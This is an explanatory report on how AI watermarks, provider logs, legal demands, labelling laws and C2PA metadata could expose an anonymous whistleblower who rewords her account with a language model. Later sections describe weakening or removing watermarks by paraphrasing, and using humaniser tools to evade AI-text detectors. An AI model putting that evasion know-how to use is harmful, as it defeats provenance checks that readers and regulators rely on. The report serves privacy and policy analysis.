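*Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026) measured how well separate watermark keys identify accounts. It tested 12 zero-bit methods, nine for text (including the green list and SynthID-Text) and three for images. Up to 16 simulated accounts, each with its own key, generated outputs from the same prompts so that differences in subject couldn't identify them.

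In the first experiment, the searcher held all the keys and knew which account each belonged to. An attribution counted as correct only if the right key had the highest score and that score passed a threshold. The threshold was set so that each key would wrongly match 1% of other accounts' outputs. With 16 accounts, every method attributed at least 96% of outputs correctly. Sixteen is close to the number of people a ministry might have left after a preliminary search, but chance matches would be a much bigger problem among the millions of accounts at a large provider.

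### Learning an account's pattern without the key

Aremu and colleagues then asked whether an outsider with no keys or detector could tell which account a text came from. The outsider trains a classifier on texts already known to come from each account, such as posts an organisation has published under its own name, and uses it on new anonymous texts. They tested this with one text watermarking method, the green list.

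Because the green list depends only on the key and the previous token, an account would always favour the same words after "the", and the classifier probably learned patterns of this kind. With 100 labelled texts per account, the classifier picked the right one of 16 accounts for 11.3% of new texts, not much better than the 6.25% expected by chance. With 4,000, it picked the right account 73.0% of the time and had it among its top three choices 90.0% of the time. For one image method, it reached 91.0% with the same number of examples.

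When all the accounts shared a key, or there was no watermark, accuracy fell to about chance, so the classifier was detecting the separate keys and not something else about the outputs. A shared key therefore protects people from this attack, but not from being recognised by their writing style or the facts they include.

Few individuals publish enough for the attack to work. A dissident with a weekly column would take 77 years to produce 4,000 texts. A company or a busy propaganda account could reach that number much sooner, as long as it kept the same key. Aremu and colleagues did not test the attack on edited texts or on watermarking methods that leave the model's average word choices unchanged. They expect it to work less well on those methods.

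An investigator may care about only one account. Aremu and colleagues tested this case by training a classifier to recognise one randomly chosen account, then running it on 100 of that account's texts and 1,500 from the other 15 accounts. It identified all 100 but also wrongly assigned 48 of the 1,500 to that account, a false-positive rate of 3.2%.

About two thirds of the flags in that test were right, because the target had written one text in 16. If the target had instead written one post in every 10,000 on a forum, the classifier would flag that post and about 320 by other people, so only about one flag in 320 would be right. A flag is more likely to be right in a small group. If the official were one of 50 equally likely suspects, a flag with the same error rate would raise the probability that she wrote the account from 2% to 39%.

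Providers already log their users' requests. Aremu and colleagues argue that per-account keys still add a way to trace writers, because logs stay with the provider while a watermark stays in the text wherever someone publishes it. An authority that obtained the keys for one investigation could keep using them on new texts without asking the provider again. The paper's experiments show that this is possible, but it doesn't report any case of an authority doing it.

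### Checking Anthropic's promise

Anthropic says that Claude's watermark "can't be traced to a specific person, organization, or chat", and that nothing in the watermark or its key would let anyone recover information about the user. If that is accurate, the watermark doesn't put an account number in the text, and Anthropic doesn't use a separate key for each account. Anthropic refers to "our key" in the singular but does not explain how it assigns keys.

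Outsiders would find it hard to confirm whether a watermark uses one shared key or a separate key for each account. Querying the Anthropic detector doesn't help much, because a provider could test a text against many keys and report only that it had found a mark.

An outsider could run a better test by adapting Desyatirikov's experiment with strings of digits to compare accounts. If two accounts had the same word preferences after the same digits, they would probably share a key. But this would take thousands of requests, and even a clear result would apply only to the accounts tested, at that time, so it couldn't rule out a different key for one person who had attracted attention.

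The classifier that Aremu and colleagues used has a similar limit. If it couldn't tell Claude accounts apart, the accounts might share a key or have separate keys whose patterns are too subtle for it to learn. None of this suggests that Anthropic's statement is false, but a writer has to take it on trust. The statement also covers only the watermark, not what Anthropic stores about the account.

### What the provider has on file

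*Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies, academics and civil-society organisations concerned with privacy and free expression. AI companies may keep account information, prompts, whole conversations and inferences about a user. An AI agent connected to someone's email, workplace chat or browser may also have access to private messages, browsing history, screenshots and passwords.

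The most dangerous record for the official is her own prompt. To have a hosted model disguise her account, she has to give it the original. Even if the rewrite hides her from every reader, the provider may still hold a draft in her own style, including details she later removed, alongside her name and payment card.

The published text can also lead an investigator to that record. If a provider stores its model's outputs, it can search them for the published wording and see which account received it. This database approach, which Srinivasan describes, doesn't require a watermark and works even on factual passages where a watermark would be weak. Editing the text would defeat a search for exact wording, but the provider could also search for outputs with a similar meaning.

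Investigators have already used quoted text to request a user's identity from a provider. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, describes a case in which the administrator of several child-abuse sites told an undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations, a U.S. agency, that he or she used ChatGPT, and shared some prompts and responses. The agency quoted these in a warrant to OpenAI for the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations. OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. According to *Forbes*, this was the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data.

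Pfefferkorn thinks the warrant was properly limited, because the quoted responses were long and specific enough to make a false match very unlikely. By contrast, a warrant for everyone who had asked ChatGPT about a certain subject would resemble the "reverse" warrants that police have sent to Google for everyone who searched for a phrase, most of whom had nothing to do with a crime. If OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can probably also find many accounts that asked about the same subject.

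A whistleblower who publishes a model's version unchanged is in the same position as the administrator, because the published text is a long, exact quotation from her own chat.

### Warrants, subpoenas and who receives them

Under OpenAI's (2026) published rules for government requests, U.S. authorities need a warrant or its equivalent to get prompts and responses, but only a subpoena for other account information. The request must unambiguously identify the account. OpenAI tells the user before it hands over data, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. It can release data without legal process in an emergency that threatens someone's life. On request, it will preserve records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the authority asks again. Foreign governments can obtain data through agreements between governments or, in some cases, directly.

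The lower legal standard for account information makes an account number in a watermark more dangerous. Under rules like OpenAI's, an investigator who has only a published text would probably need a warrant, because the provider would have to search users' conversations. An investigator who could read an account number from the text would need only the name on the account, which can be obtained with a subpoena. U.S. agencies can issue some subpoenas without a judge's approval.

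Other companies' rules are less clear. Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) notes that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, asks for "a subpoena, court order, or warrant" without specifying which data requires which. The FBI used a warrant to obtain a suspect's Grok prompts. Pfefferkorn argues that U.S. law already requires a warrant for prompts and responses because they are the contents of electronic communications, like emails.

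A U.S. Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026 may strengthen that argument. In *Chatrie v. United States*, police investigating a bank robbery had used a warrant to get phone location records from Google. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), the Court held that obtaining such records from a company is a search. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable. The case did not concern chatbots, and Pfefferkorn had predicted that any ruling would leave room for argument about them.

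Demands for chatbot records are still rare but growing quickly. OpenAI received 13 government requests for prompts and responses in the second half of 2024. It received 146 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page.

| Requests to OpenAI | July–Dec 2024 | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account information only | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Prompts and responses | 13 | 75 | 146 |
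| Emergencies | 1 | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in 62 of the 75 cases where a government requested prompts and responses, and in 146 of the 224 where one requested only account information. Anthropic reported no requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two requests for prompts and responses, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. It also received 20 requests for other information and provided data for seven. The totals don't show how many requests concerned serious crimes and how many concerned leaks or criticism.

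In addition to handling government requests, OpenAI has a procedure for people who want user data for civil lawsuits. A company suing over a leak could try to use it.

### Subpoenas for anonymous critics

Demands to identify government critics are well documented for services other than chatbots. EFF, an American digital-rights group, has listed subpoenas that the U.S. Department of Homeland Security sent to technology companies in 2025 and 2026. The targets included a retired Philadelphia resident who had emailed criticism to a prosecutor, and Instagram and Facebook accounts used to document immigration raids. The list includes no demand for chatbot records.

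The department withdrew many of these subpoenas after a user went to court or a company objected. In two cases, a grand jury subpoena replaced the withdrawn one. Other companies complied. Google gave the immigration agency data about an international student who had attended a protest, and PayPal disclosed data about a racial-justice organisation 13 days after the date of the subpoena.

The number of withdrawals doesn't mean that most such demands fail. EFF points out that these subpoenas usually become public only when a user receives notice and challenges them, or when a company reports them. A user who never hears about a subpoena can't challenge it and is unlikely to appear on the list. A ban on telling the user therefore removes the main chance to object.

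A subpoena identifies a writer only if the account leads to a real person, and identity checks make that more likely. In April 2026 Anthropic began requiring some Claude users to prove their identity. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude*, these users need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic said the checks applied to "a few use cases", so a Claude account doesn't necessarily have an ID attached.

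Persona, an outside company, holds the identity documents, and Anthropic says it does not store the images directly. Anthropic also says it never shares the data for purposes unrelated to "verification and compliance", a phrase that could cover a legal demand. An official who opened an account with a throwaway email address would lose that protection if she had to pass the identity check. An exile whose government had cancelled their passport might not be able to pass it.

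A workplace account can expose a writer even if nobody makes a legal demand to the provider. Anthropic asks government agencies that want customer data to request it directly from the customer where possible. If the official used an AI service that her ministry pays for, the ministry would be the customer and might be able to read her conversations itself.

### Running the model at home

When someone runs a model locally, no provider stores their prompts. A lack of stored records can protect users when a company receives legal requests for their data. CyberInsider reports that Proton VPN, a service that hides its users' internet addresses, received 47 legally binding requests for user information in the first half of 2026 and gave no data for any of them, because it doesn't log who connects to its servers.

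Hosted services can also choose to store less. Pfefferkorn recounts that warrants for data on everyone in a given area grew to more than a quarter of all warrants Google received in the United States. Google later changed how it stored location history so that it could no longer answer them. An AI company could do the same with old conversations, but users would have no simple way to check.

A local model moves the risk to the writer's own machine. Someone who seized an unencrypted laptop could find any chats the software had saved and any drafts left in backups or deleted files. If she downloaded the model at work, the ministry's network logs might show it. Those logs would show only that she had a model, whereas a provider's records could contain her account of the wrongdoing.

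A local model may protect less against style analysis than a leading hosted model, but Khan and colleagues found that the protection isn't negligible even with a model small enough for a laptop. Only 50 people already know the official's facts and opinions, so a somewhat weaker disguise is probably worth accepting to avoid creating a copy of her draft elsewhere.

### A different version for each reader

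Even if the official avoids AI, the document she leaks can identify her. An employer can vary a document slightly for each recipient, so that a leaked copy shows who received it. People often call this a canary trap. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla once identified a leaker by sending staff emails that looked identical, but each had a different pattern of single and double spaces between sentences.

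Retyping an email would remove the spaces but not differences in wording, such as "release the funds" in one copy and "pay out the money" in another. Each place with two possible wordings doubles the number of versions, so six places give 64, enough for each of the 50 officials to receive a different one. If the official quotes a passage that contains only two of the six places, the ministry can still narrow its search from 50 people to 12 or 13.

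Language models make the versions much easier to write. *SAEMark* (2025) summarises several methods that use a model to reword an existing text so that it carries a message. In one of them, a trained classifier reads one bit from each segment. The ministry would need only six bits to distinguish 50 recipients, far fewer than a chatbot provider needs to number its accounts. Zhu and colleagues note that later editing or paraphrasing can weaken such marks.

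Rewriting her account would therefore help the official only if the ministry had varied the words and not the facts. Suppose her copy of a memo says the minister's office received the audit on 3 March, while other copies say 2 March or 4 March. A good rewrite will keep the date, which will point to her. Writing "in early March" would avoid this, as would leaving out any detail that she knows only from one document. However, the ministry can't vary important facts very freely, or its staff will make mistakes.

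She could also compare her copy with a colleague's and remove whatever differs. Distributors of films and other digital goods have long faced the same tactic, and Cohen and colleagues describe the cryptographic defense, called a fingerprinting code. Each copy of a film has a different pattern of small changes across its scenes. If several reviewers combine scenes from their copies to hide the source, the distributor can still identify at least one of them from the pattern in the combined version, provided that no more than a set number took part. But in the scheme Cohen and colleagues built for language models, doubling the number of people who can collude requires more than four times as much marked text, so a one-page memo is probably too short for the scheme to work against even a small group.

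Comparing copies is also risky, because the colleague then knows that she was interested in the document. An employer may read too much into a match, which identifies only the person who received that version. The recipient might have forwarded it, printed it or left it open on a screen.

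## What do labelling laws and signed metadata record about a writer?

European Union law requires AI providers to mark text as machine-made, but it doesn't require them to record who asked for it. China's rules come closer to identifying a writer because they combine numbered content with real-name accounts. Signed metadata can also contain a name, but it is attached to a file rather than to the words in it, so it is a bigger danger to someone who sends a document than to someone who pastes text into a web page.

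### What the EU makes providers mark

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers, which put AI systems on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally. Under Article 50(2), providers must mark their systems' output so that software can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. Under Article 50(4), deployers must put a visible label on some published text. Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers had until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

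The Act lets providers choose the technique. Six independent experts set out the details in a Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as a way to comply. Companies that don't sign must show compliance some other way.

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, sets different marking requirements for text depending on where it appears. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's on-screen answer, can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text in a file, such as a PDF or Word document, needs both a watermark and signed metadata. Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no watermark because current methods can't mark it reliably.

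The metadata must show whether AI generated or altered the content, and include a time stamp if the system knows the time. The Code also encourages providers to add the names of the company and the AI system. It advises them to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, in which case they should store it in a separate field.

A company name and a time can still narrow down who wrote a text. Suppose the official has a chatbot export her account as a Word file, and a newspaper posts that file online. The file contains no name, but its metadata show which company's model she used and that the file dates from 21:14 on a Tuesday. In the earlier example, only eight of the 50 suspects had used that service. If the ministry's network logs show that two of the eight were connected to it at 21:14, her anonymity set falls to two.

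She could copy the words into a new document, but her word processor might then list her as the new document's author. The Code also requires signatories to forbid users from deliberately removing metadata marks. It makes exceptions for legitimate purposes such as security audits and research, but doesn't mention protecting a source. The ban would be part of a provider's terms of use rather than a law, and copying the words might not count as removal.

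### Whether the mark may identify the user

The strongest protection for writers is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Under these guidelines, marking focuses on how the content was made, "not on who created the content", and providers should not process information about the creator for marking or detection. That seems to rule out putting an account number in a watermark added to comply with Article 50.

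However, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A provider could also argue that it needed the account number for something else, such as preventing abuse. EU data protection law would still apply, but users would first have to discover that the number was there.

Under the Code (Bontcheva and colleagues), a provider may choose to log its model's outputs so that it can later check whether a text came from its system. If it does, it must store only the output, respect the protection of journalists' sources, delete the logs once they are no longer needed, and give users control over what it stores and for how long. These limits apply only to logs kept for detection. The Code doesn't require providers to keep prompts, but it doesn't stop them from keeping prompts for other reasons, so the official's original draft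 may still be obtainable with a warrant.

Signatories must also offer a detector. They can restrict the detector for free-form text to verified experts while it remains unreliable, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. The Code gives these experts unlimited free use, and its list includes journalists, researchers and fact-checkers, but also regulators and law enforcement. If better watermarks make the detector reliable, signatories must lift the restriction, and the ministry could then test the official's account without anyone's permission.

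The provider must delete submitted text as soon as the test is over and can't use it for unrelated purposes. If the provider obeys these rules, a newspaper can test a leak without giving the provider a copy to compare with its users' accounts. But the detector must report any extra information it finds in the mark, which could include the time.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. One option in the Code is a "signpost", a public mark in the content that shows which company's detector to use. An ordinary reader would then not have to run every detector in turn. The ministry could also see whose model the official had used, even without access to the detector. A shared detector or a common way of sending queries would also satisfy the Code, and neither would need a public mark in her text.

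### When a model only edits a text

Article 50(2) exempts systems that help with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user gave them. Under the guidelines, grammar correction, spellchecking, light polishing and translation are exempt, but summaries need a mark, and so does "paraphrasing or rewriting text that changes style, structure and meaning".

A provider would probably have to mark the official's disguised account. Her request doesn't quite match that example, because she wants the model to change her style and keep her meaning. But elsewhere the guidelines class editing as more than standard if it materially affects a text's "meaning, style or intent", so a change of style is enough. Most exempt edits would leave her style intact, so they would do little to hide her.

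When an exile has a model translate a statement from Persian, the provider is exempt from the duty to mark the translation. The exile may gain nothing from this, because the exemption doesn't give the writer a right to an unmarked translation. Marking everything is simpler for a provider than sorting translations from essays, and Claude's translations, for example, can carry its watermark.

A writer who runs a local model may still get unmarked text, because Article 50 applies to complete AI systems, including open-source ones, but not directly to a model's weights. The Commission encourages developers who publish weights to build in marking but does not require it.

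### Who has to add a visible label

For text, Article 50(4) requires a visible label on AI-generated or manipulated writing published to inform the public about a matter of public interest. The guidelines count politics and public administration as such matters, so the official's account would qualify, but that doesn't necessarily mean she has to label it.

The Act excludes individuals who use AI in a "purely personal, non-professional activity". One example in the guidelines is people who make deepfakes and share them on social media. An activity is professional if it regularly brings in money or is part of a person's trade, business or freelance work. The official, who posts one account and earns nothing from it, is probably exempt. A dissident who lives on subscriptions to a weekly column probably isn't, and neither is an exiled journalist.

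Before the final guidelines appeared, the law firms William Fry and Gleiss Lutz expected this exclusion to be read more narrowly. William Fry argued that a private person's deepfake criticising a local politician would still need a label, because it could influence public debate. The final guidelines are more favourable to private individuals, but a court could still disagree with them. The exclusion removes only the duty to label, so the provider still has to add its watermark.

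The duty also covers a deployer outside the EU that foresees that people in the EU will use the output. A professional exile publication in another country may therefore have to label text it aims at European readers.

A newspaper that publishes the official's reworded account isn't a deployer under the guidelines, because it only distributes another person's AI-generated content. But if the newspaper's own staff run her account through a model to protect her, the newspaper becomes a deployer and needs either a label or an exemption.

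### Can an anonymous publisher avoid the label?

A deployer can leave off the label if a human has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer has to examine the substance and at least check the facts, so a spellcheck isn't enough.

The exemption no longer applies if a model substantially changes a text after the editor has approved it. A newspaper that has a model reword an approved article to disguise the source's style would have to review it again. A second review is sensible anyway, since the rewording might have altered an accusation.

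The Act requires someone to hold editorial responsibility, but it doesn't require the publisher to print that person's name. Under the guidelines, publishers should also state publicly who is responsible and how to contact them, but they can give an organisation, an individual or a job title. An organisation could therefore list itself, or perhaps just "the editor" with an email address, and keep its staff's names private.

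Keeping the responsible person's details from the authorities is harder. Under the Code, signatories that aren't already subject to media regulation must record the name, role and contact details of the responsible person or organisation. They must also cooperate with the authorities that enforce the Act. The Code says these duties should not affect the protection of journalists' sources, but an editor who is personally at risk isn't the same as a source.

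A lone blogger with a pen name has the weakest claim. The blogger may have checked every fact, and could argue that a responsible person exists even if nobody knows who that is. But under the guidelines, that person should have ultimate legal responsibility, and an authority can't easily enforce that against someone it can't identify. Courts don't have to follow the guidelines, so the argument might succeed, but relying on it would be risky.

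The safer choice is to add the label, which discloses that AI generated or modified the text but doesn't name anyone. A pseudonymous professional in the EU can therefore publish lawfully without revealing their name, but may have to disclose that they used a model. Margaret McIntyre had no such option, because Ohio law required her name on the leaflet.

### Rules in China, India and California

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text as well as images, audio and video. Chatbots and writing tools must put a visible label on the text they generate and an "implicit label" in the file's metadata, which contains the provider's name or code and a content number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

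A content number doesn't name anyone, but a provider could use it to find the account in its own records. Separate Chinese rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require providers to verify users' real identities, for instance through a phone number or national identity number. Together, the two sets of rules could let a provider trace a file to a person without analysing the writing.

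Users can ask for text without the visible label. The provider may agree once the user has accepted responsibility for labelling it, but must then keep logs, including who received the text, for at least six months. A dissident who wants unlabelled text would join a list of people who had asked for it, which could be a much smaller group than all the provider's users.

Since an amendment in February 2026, India's rules for online intermediaries have required a visible label on synthetic content and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier. But the rules define synthetic content as audio, visual or audiovisual material, so they don't cover an ordinary written statement. The identifier must point to the computer resource that made the content, not to the user.

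California's SB 942, passed in 2024, requires large providers to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text. The disclosure contains the provider's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. The law also distinguishes system provenance data from personal provenance data. System provenance data describe the tool or the content's authenticity and can't reasonably be associated with a particular user. Personal provenance data contain personal information, or details of a device or service that could reasonably be associated with a particular user.

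The free detector that SB 942 requires can show the first kind but not the second. This protects a creator from curious members of the public, but less so from someone who can read the data in another way, because it restricts what the detector reveals rather than what the file contains.

| Rules | Is text covered? | What the provider must attach | Possible link to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 50(2), under the Code | Yes | A watermark, plus signed metadata in files | None required; time stamps can narrow a search |
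| China's measures | Yes | A visible label, plus a content number in files | Real-name accounts and, for unlabelled text, logs |
| India's amended rules | No | A visible label and, where feasible, a unique identifier | The identifier points to the tool |
| California's SB 942 | No | A hidden disclosure with a time and unique identifier | The public detector must not show personal data |

Gleichauf and Geer expected most makers of watermarks to want them to include a unique identifier, the time and the authorship. These laws require the first two in various combinations, but none requires the author's name in the mark.

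### How C2PA metadata works

The EU Code requires signed metadata in files but does not name a standard. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which began in 2021. A C2PA record, called a manifest, lists facts about a file, such as which program made it, when, and what edits followed. It also includes a hash, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. Even a tiny change produces a different hash.

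The signer then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public certificate can check that the signature is valid and that the file still matches its hash. Passing both checks shows that nobody has altered the file or the record since the signing, but not that the file's contents are true.

For text, the manifest attaches to a document such as a PDF. If a reader copies a paragraph into an email, the email won't include the manifest. C2PA's security guidance allows for signers that are services or devices, and for people who use a pseudonym or stay completely anonymous. A PDF from a chatbot could therefore carry the provider's signature and nothing about the user.

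*Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kate Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a review for the World Privacy Forum, describes how identity was removed from the core standard and then restored through an extension. In January 2024, version 2.0 of the standard removed references to the identity of people and organisations. A month later, a separate body called the Creator Assertions Working Group began discussing how to add them back. It approved its first identity specification in September 2024, and software can now use this to attach a verified identity to a C2PA record.

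C2PA has two main safeguards against unwanted disclosure. Its specifications call for systems to let creators opt in, and they allow people to redact some sensitive details, such as a location. But Kaye and Dixon point out that a company that builds a product on the standard can override the privacy guidance. Redaction doesn't work for every kind of data, and according to C2PA's own assessment of possible harms, redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases.

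### How a name could get into a file

*C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, by the human rights group WITNESS, examines what might go wrong with these credentials. WITNESS is a member of C2PA and supports provenance tools in principle. The paper's scenarios are hypothetical and mostly concern images and video, so they show how a writer could be exposed but not how often it happens.

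Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* describes a scenario in which a documentary filmmaker gives her name, email address and country when she installs her editing software. By default, the software uses the CAWG extension to attach her account details to every file she exports, and she has never opened the advanced menu where she could turn this off. When she later films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation, her name is still attached to the file.

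Software that includes a writer's identity by default can expose her even if she hasn't used AI, and even though she agreed, in a sense, to provide her details. An opt-in rule protects people only if the software makes the choice clear and leaves identity off until they turn it on. A PDF editor with the same default could expose a whistleblower.

In another scenario, a human rights organisation removes its field workers' names from footage of a conflict, but the manifest still shows which program signed the footage. The organisation uses the same program for work it publishes openly. A hostile government that already knows the organisation has staff in the area searches an index of manifests and finds the match. The anonymity set is then everyone who used that program in that region at that time, which could be very few people.

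A pseudonymous dissident could make the same mistake with documents by using one unusual program for both anonymous reports and work under their own name. A common program would reveal much less. If all 50 officials use the ministry's standard word processor, the program's signature on a leaked file doesn't narrow the search among them.

WITNESS also warns that governments could require people to identify themselves. Nothing in the C2PA standard prevents a law that requires journalists to register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. The software would process these credentials like any others, so protection for journalists would have to come from courts or legislatures.

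Readers can leave traces too. Some software contacts an outside server to check a manifest, and the server may log the reader's internet address, the time and which file was checked. A ministry employee who checked a colleague's leaked PDF from the office could attract suspicion even if they were only curious.

*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes several ways to reduce these risks, including one that would let a photographer show a link to a news agency without the agency being able to identify which photographer it was. Deleting the manifest is simpler. C2PA acknowledges that its standard doesn't prevent complete removal, although its guidance suggests storing manifests elsewhere so that software can match a stripped file to its record.

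Removing the manifest may also make people trust the file less. Kaye and Dixon found that software relying on C2PA can treat a missing record as a reason for doubt. The official can avoid sending a manifest by publishing only the text of her account, but the text may still contain a watermark if a hosted model reworded it.

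## What happens when an anonymous text is found to be AI-written?

Finding that an anonymous text is AI-written can narrow the search for its writer, especially if the finding also shows which company's model she used. She can lose more protection this way than she gained by rewriting the text with AI. The finding also gives her opponents a reason to tell readers to ignore her. It is less clear how far readers would discount her account. AI labels have made little difference in experiments, but these mostly tested news and policy arguments rather than witness accounts.

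### Four ways to publish

The official could publish her account in her own words, or have it reworded by a hosted model with a watermark, a local model, or a human editor she trusts. The percentages in the table are the probabilities the ministry would assign to her being the author. They use the invented style factors from the earlier example (16 for her own style and 3 after rewriting) and assume that the facts in her account fit all 50 suspects.

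| Choice | Exposure to attribution | Likelihood of an AI verdict | Records left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own words | About 25% | Very low | Her own drafts |
| Hosted model with a watermark | About 6%, but 43% if the watermark leaves only five suspects | High, from the watermark and from detectors | The provider's copy of her draft, her account details and perhaps network logs |
| Local model | About 6%, or more if the model disguises her less well | High from detectors; usually no watermark | Files on her machine and perhaps a record of the download |
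| Trusted human editor | Depends on the editor's skill; the editor also knows who she is | Low, unless the editor uses AI | Messages between them and the editor's copy |

If the official publishes in her own words, her style could identify her. SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a Claude Opus model named the journalist Kelsey Piper from 125 words of an unpublished political column. Piper asked a friend to repeat the test on another computer, in case the system had hidden information about its user, and got the same result. A model is unlikely to recognise the official, who has published nothing, but her ministry could compare the text with her memos.

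Rewriting with either kind of model hides more of her style and will probably get the text flagged. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) compared original academic abstracts with versions that Gemini 3 Flash had modified. For abstracts from 2013–2015, the detector Pangram would give a random modified abstract a higher AI score than a random original 98% of the time. For those from 2023–2025, the figure was 91%, perhaps because some of the recent originals already had AI help. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) warns that a person's Arabic writing may also look AI-generated to detectors after only slight polishing.

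Her instructions to the model matter too. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that models asked to polish a review sometimes added new content when they were given the paper under review and a generous word limit, but no instruction to preserve the content. Pangram was more likely to flag the reviews with additions. In an accusation against a minister, an invented detail would do much more damage than a flag. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (Shokri, 2025) points out that rewriting hides some people better than others, so an experiment's average result may not apply to her.

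A human editor can check with the writer that her accusation still means what she intended, but a detector may still judge the edited text to be AI-written. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts before and after professional editing. Some detectors gave the edited versions lower AI scores and others gave them higher ones, with bigger shifts after heavier editing. For six of the 13, the shifts were too small to matter in practice.

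The editor also brings new risks. If the editor has published a lot, a model might recognise the editor's style in the account, and the ministry could then ask which of its staff the editor knows. The editor may also be pressured to name her. An editor who uses a chatbot without telling her would send her draft to the chatbot's provider.

### How a watermark shrinks the anonymity set

Suppose someone finds a provider's watermark in the account, and the ministry knows that only five of the 50 officials use that provider. Her anonymity set shrinks from 50 to five, and the probability that she is the author rises from 2% to 20% before anyone looks at the writing style.

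The watermark can therefore undo the benefit of the rewriting. If only four other suspects are left, the odds that she is the author are 3:4, or 43%, even with a style factor of only 3. Had she published in her own words, the probability would have been 25%. With these figures, rewriting with the watermarked model helps her only if more than about ten of the 50 use that provider. If 20 do, the probability is 14%.

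This assumes that the ministry has a complete list of users, which it probably doesn't, because people also use chatbots at home. Suppose that if a known user wrote the account, there was a 50% chance that they used this provider's model to reword it, and that for any other official the chance was 5%. After finding the watermark, the ministry should assign each of the five known users about a 10.5% probability of being the author, and each of the other 45 officials about 1%. Together, the five would account for only slightly more than half of the total probability.

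A ministry that ignored this and investigated only the five might miss her. If she had used the model secretly at home, all five would be innocent, and the ministry would suspect them instead of her because of the watermark.

The ministry could narrow its search without access to the detector. A newspaper or fact-checker with access might test the account and report that it contains Claude's watermark, and the ministry would then know which company's customers to investigate. An editor who wants to be open with readers could say that a model reworded the account but leave out the company's name.

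She can't check for the watermark herself, but she might be able to ask someone with access to the detector, since Anthropic also lists educational organisations and civil-society groups in the EU as eligible. She would then know whether to reword the text again, but she would have to trust the group with her unpublished account.

### Rewording for privacy also removes watermarks

If the official found out that her text had a watermark, she could have a local model reword it to weaken or remove the mark. *Watermarks Are Statistical Signals Not Authenticity Layers* estimates that after 20% of the tokens are replaced, a tester can need about five times as much text for the same confidence. A watermark that was detectable in 200 tokens would then require about 1,000, which is more than many short statements contain.

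A propagandist who wants to pass off machine-written posts as the work of ordinary citizens would reword them in the same way. Anyone looking at the two texts could see that the watermark was weak or missing, but not why the text had been reworded. A rule against removing watermarks would therefore also apply to the official's second rewrite, unless it made an exception for her purpose, and she might have to explain that purpose to somebody to qualify.

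Programs called "humanisers", which reword AI text so that detectors judge it to be human, do not always work. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, a humaniser called Undetectable AI reduced detection of AI-labelled text to below 4%. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, the detector Pangram still labelled 44.6% of one set of humanised AI reviews as AI and another 48.2% as mixed. A humaniser that works on one kind of text or against one version of a detector may therefore fail on other text or against another version.

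Humanising can also backfire on honest writers. In the peer-review experiments, Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged human-written, AI-polished reviews more often after humanising than before. The official's account would also be human-written and AI-polished, so running it through a humaniser to avoid an AI verdict might make one more likely. The humaniser's operator would also have a copy of her account.

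### How readers respond to an AI label

Labeling a text as AI-written usually makes readers trust it slightly less, if it has any effect. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt tested this in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) on 3,861 British adults from a random sample. In mid-2024, each person read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. About half saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying ChatGPT had generated the report.

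The label lowered the article's average accuracy rating by 0.163 on a five-point scale, roughly as if one reader in six had rated it a point lower. Readers of the labelled article were also less interested in learning about the policy. Their support for the policy and their general concern about online misinformation didn't change significantly. Telling people beforehand about generative AI and its use in news reduced the label's effect on accuracy ratings.

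Labels had even less effect in an American experiment. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 people a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

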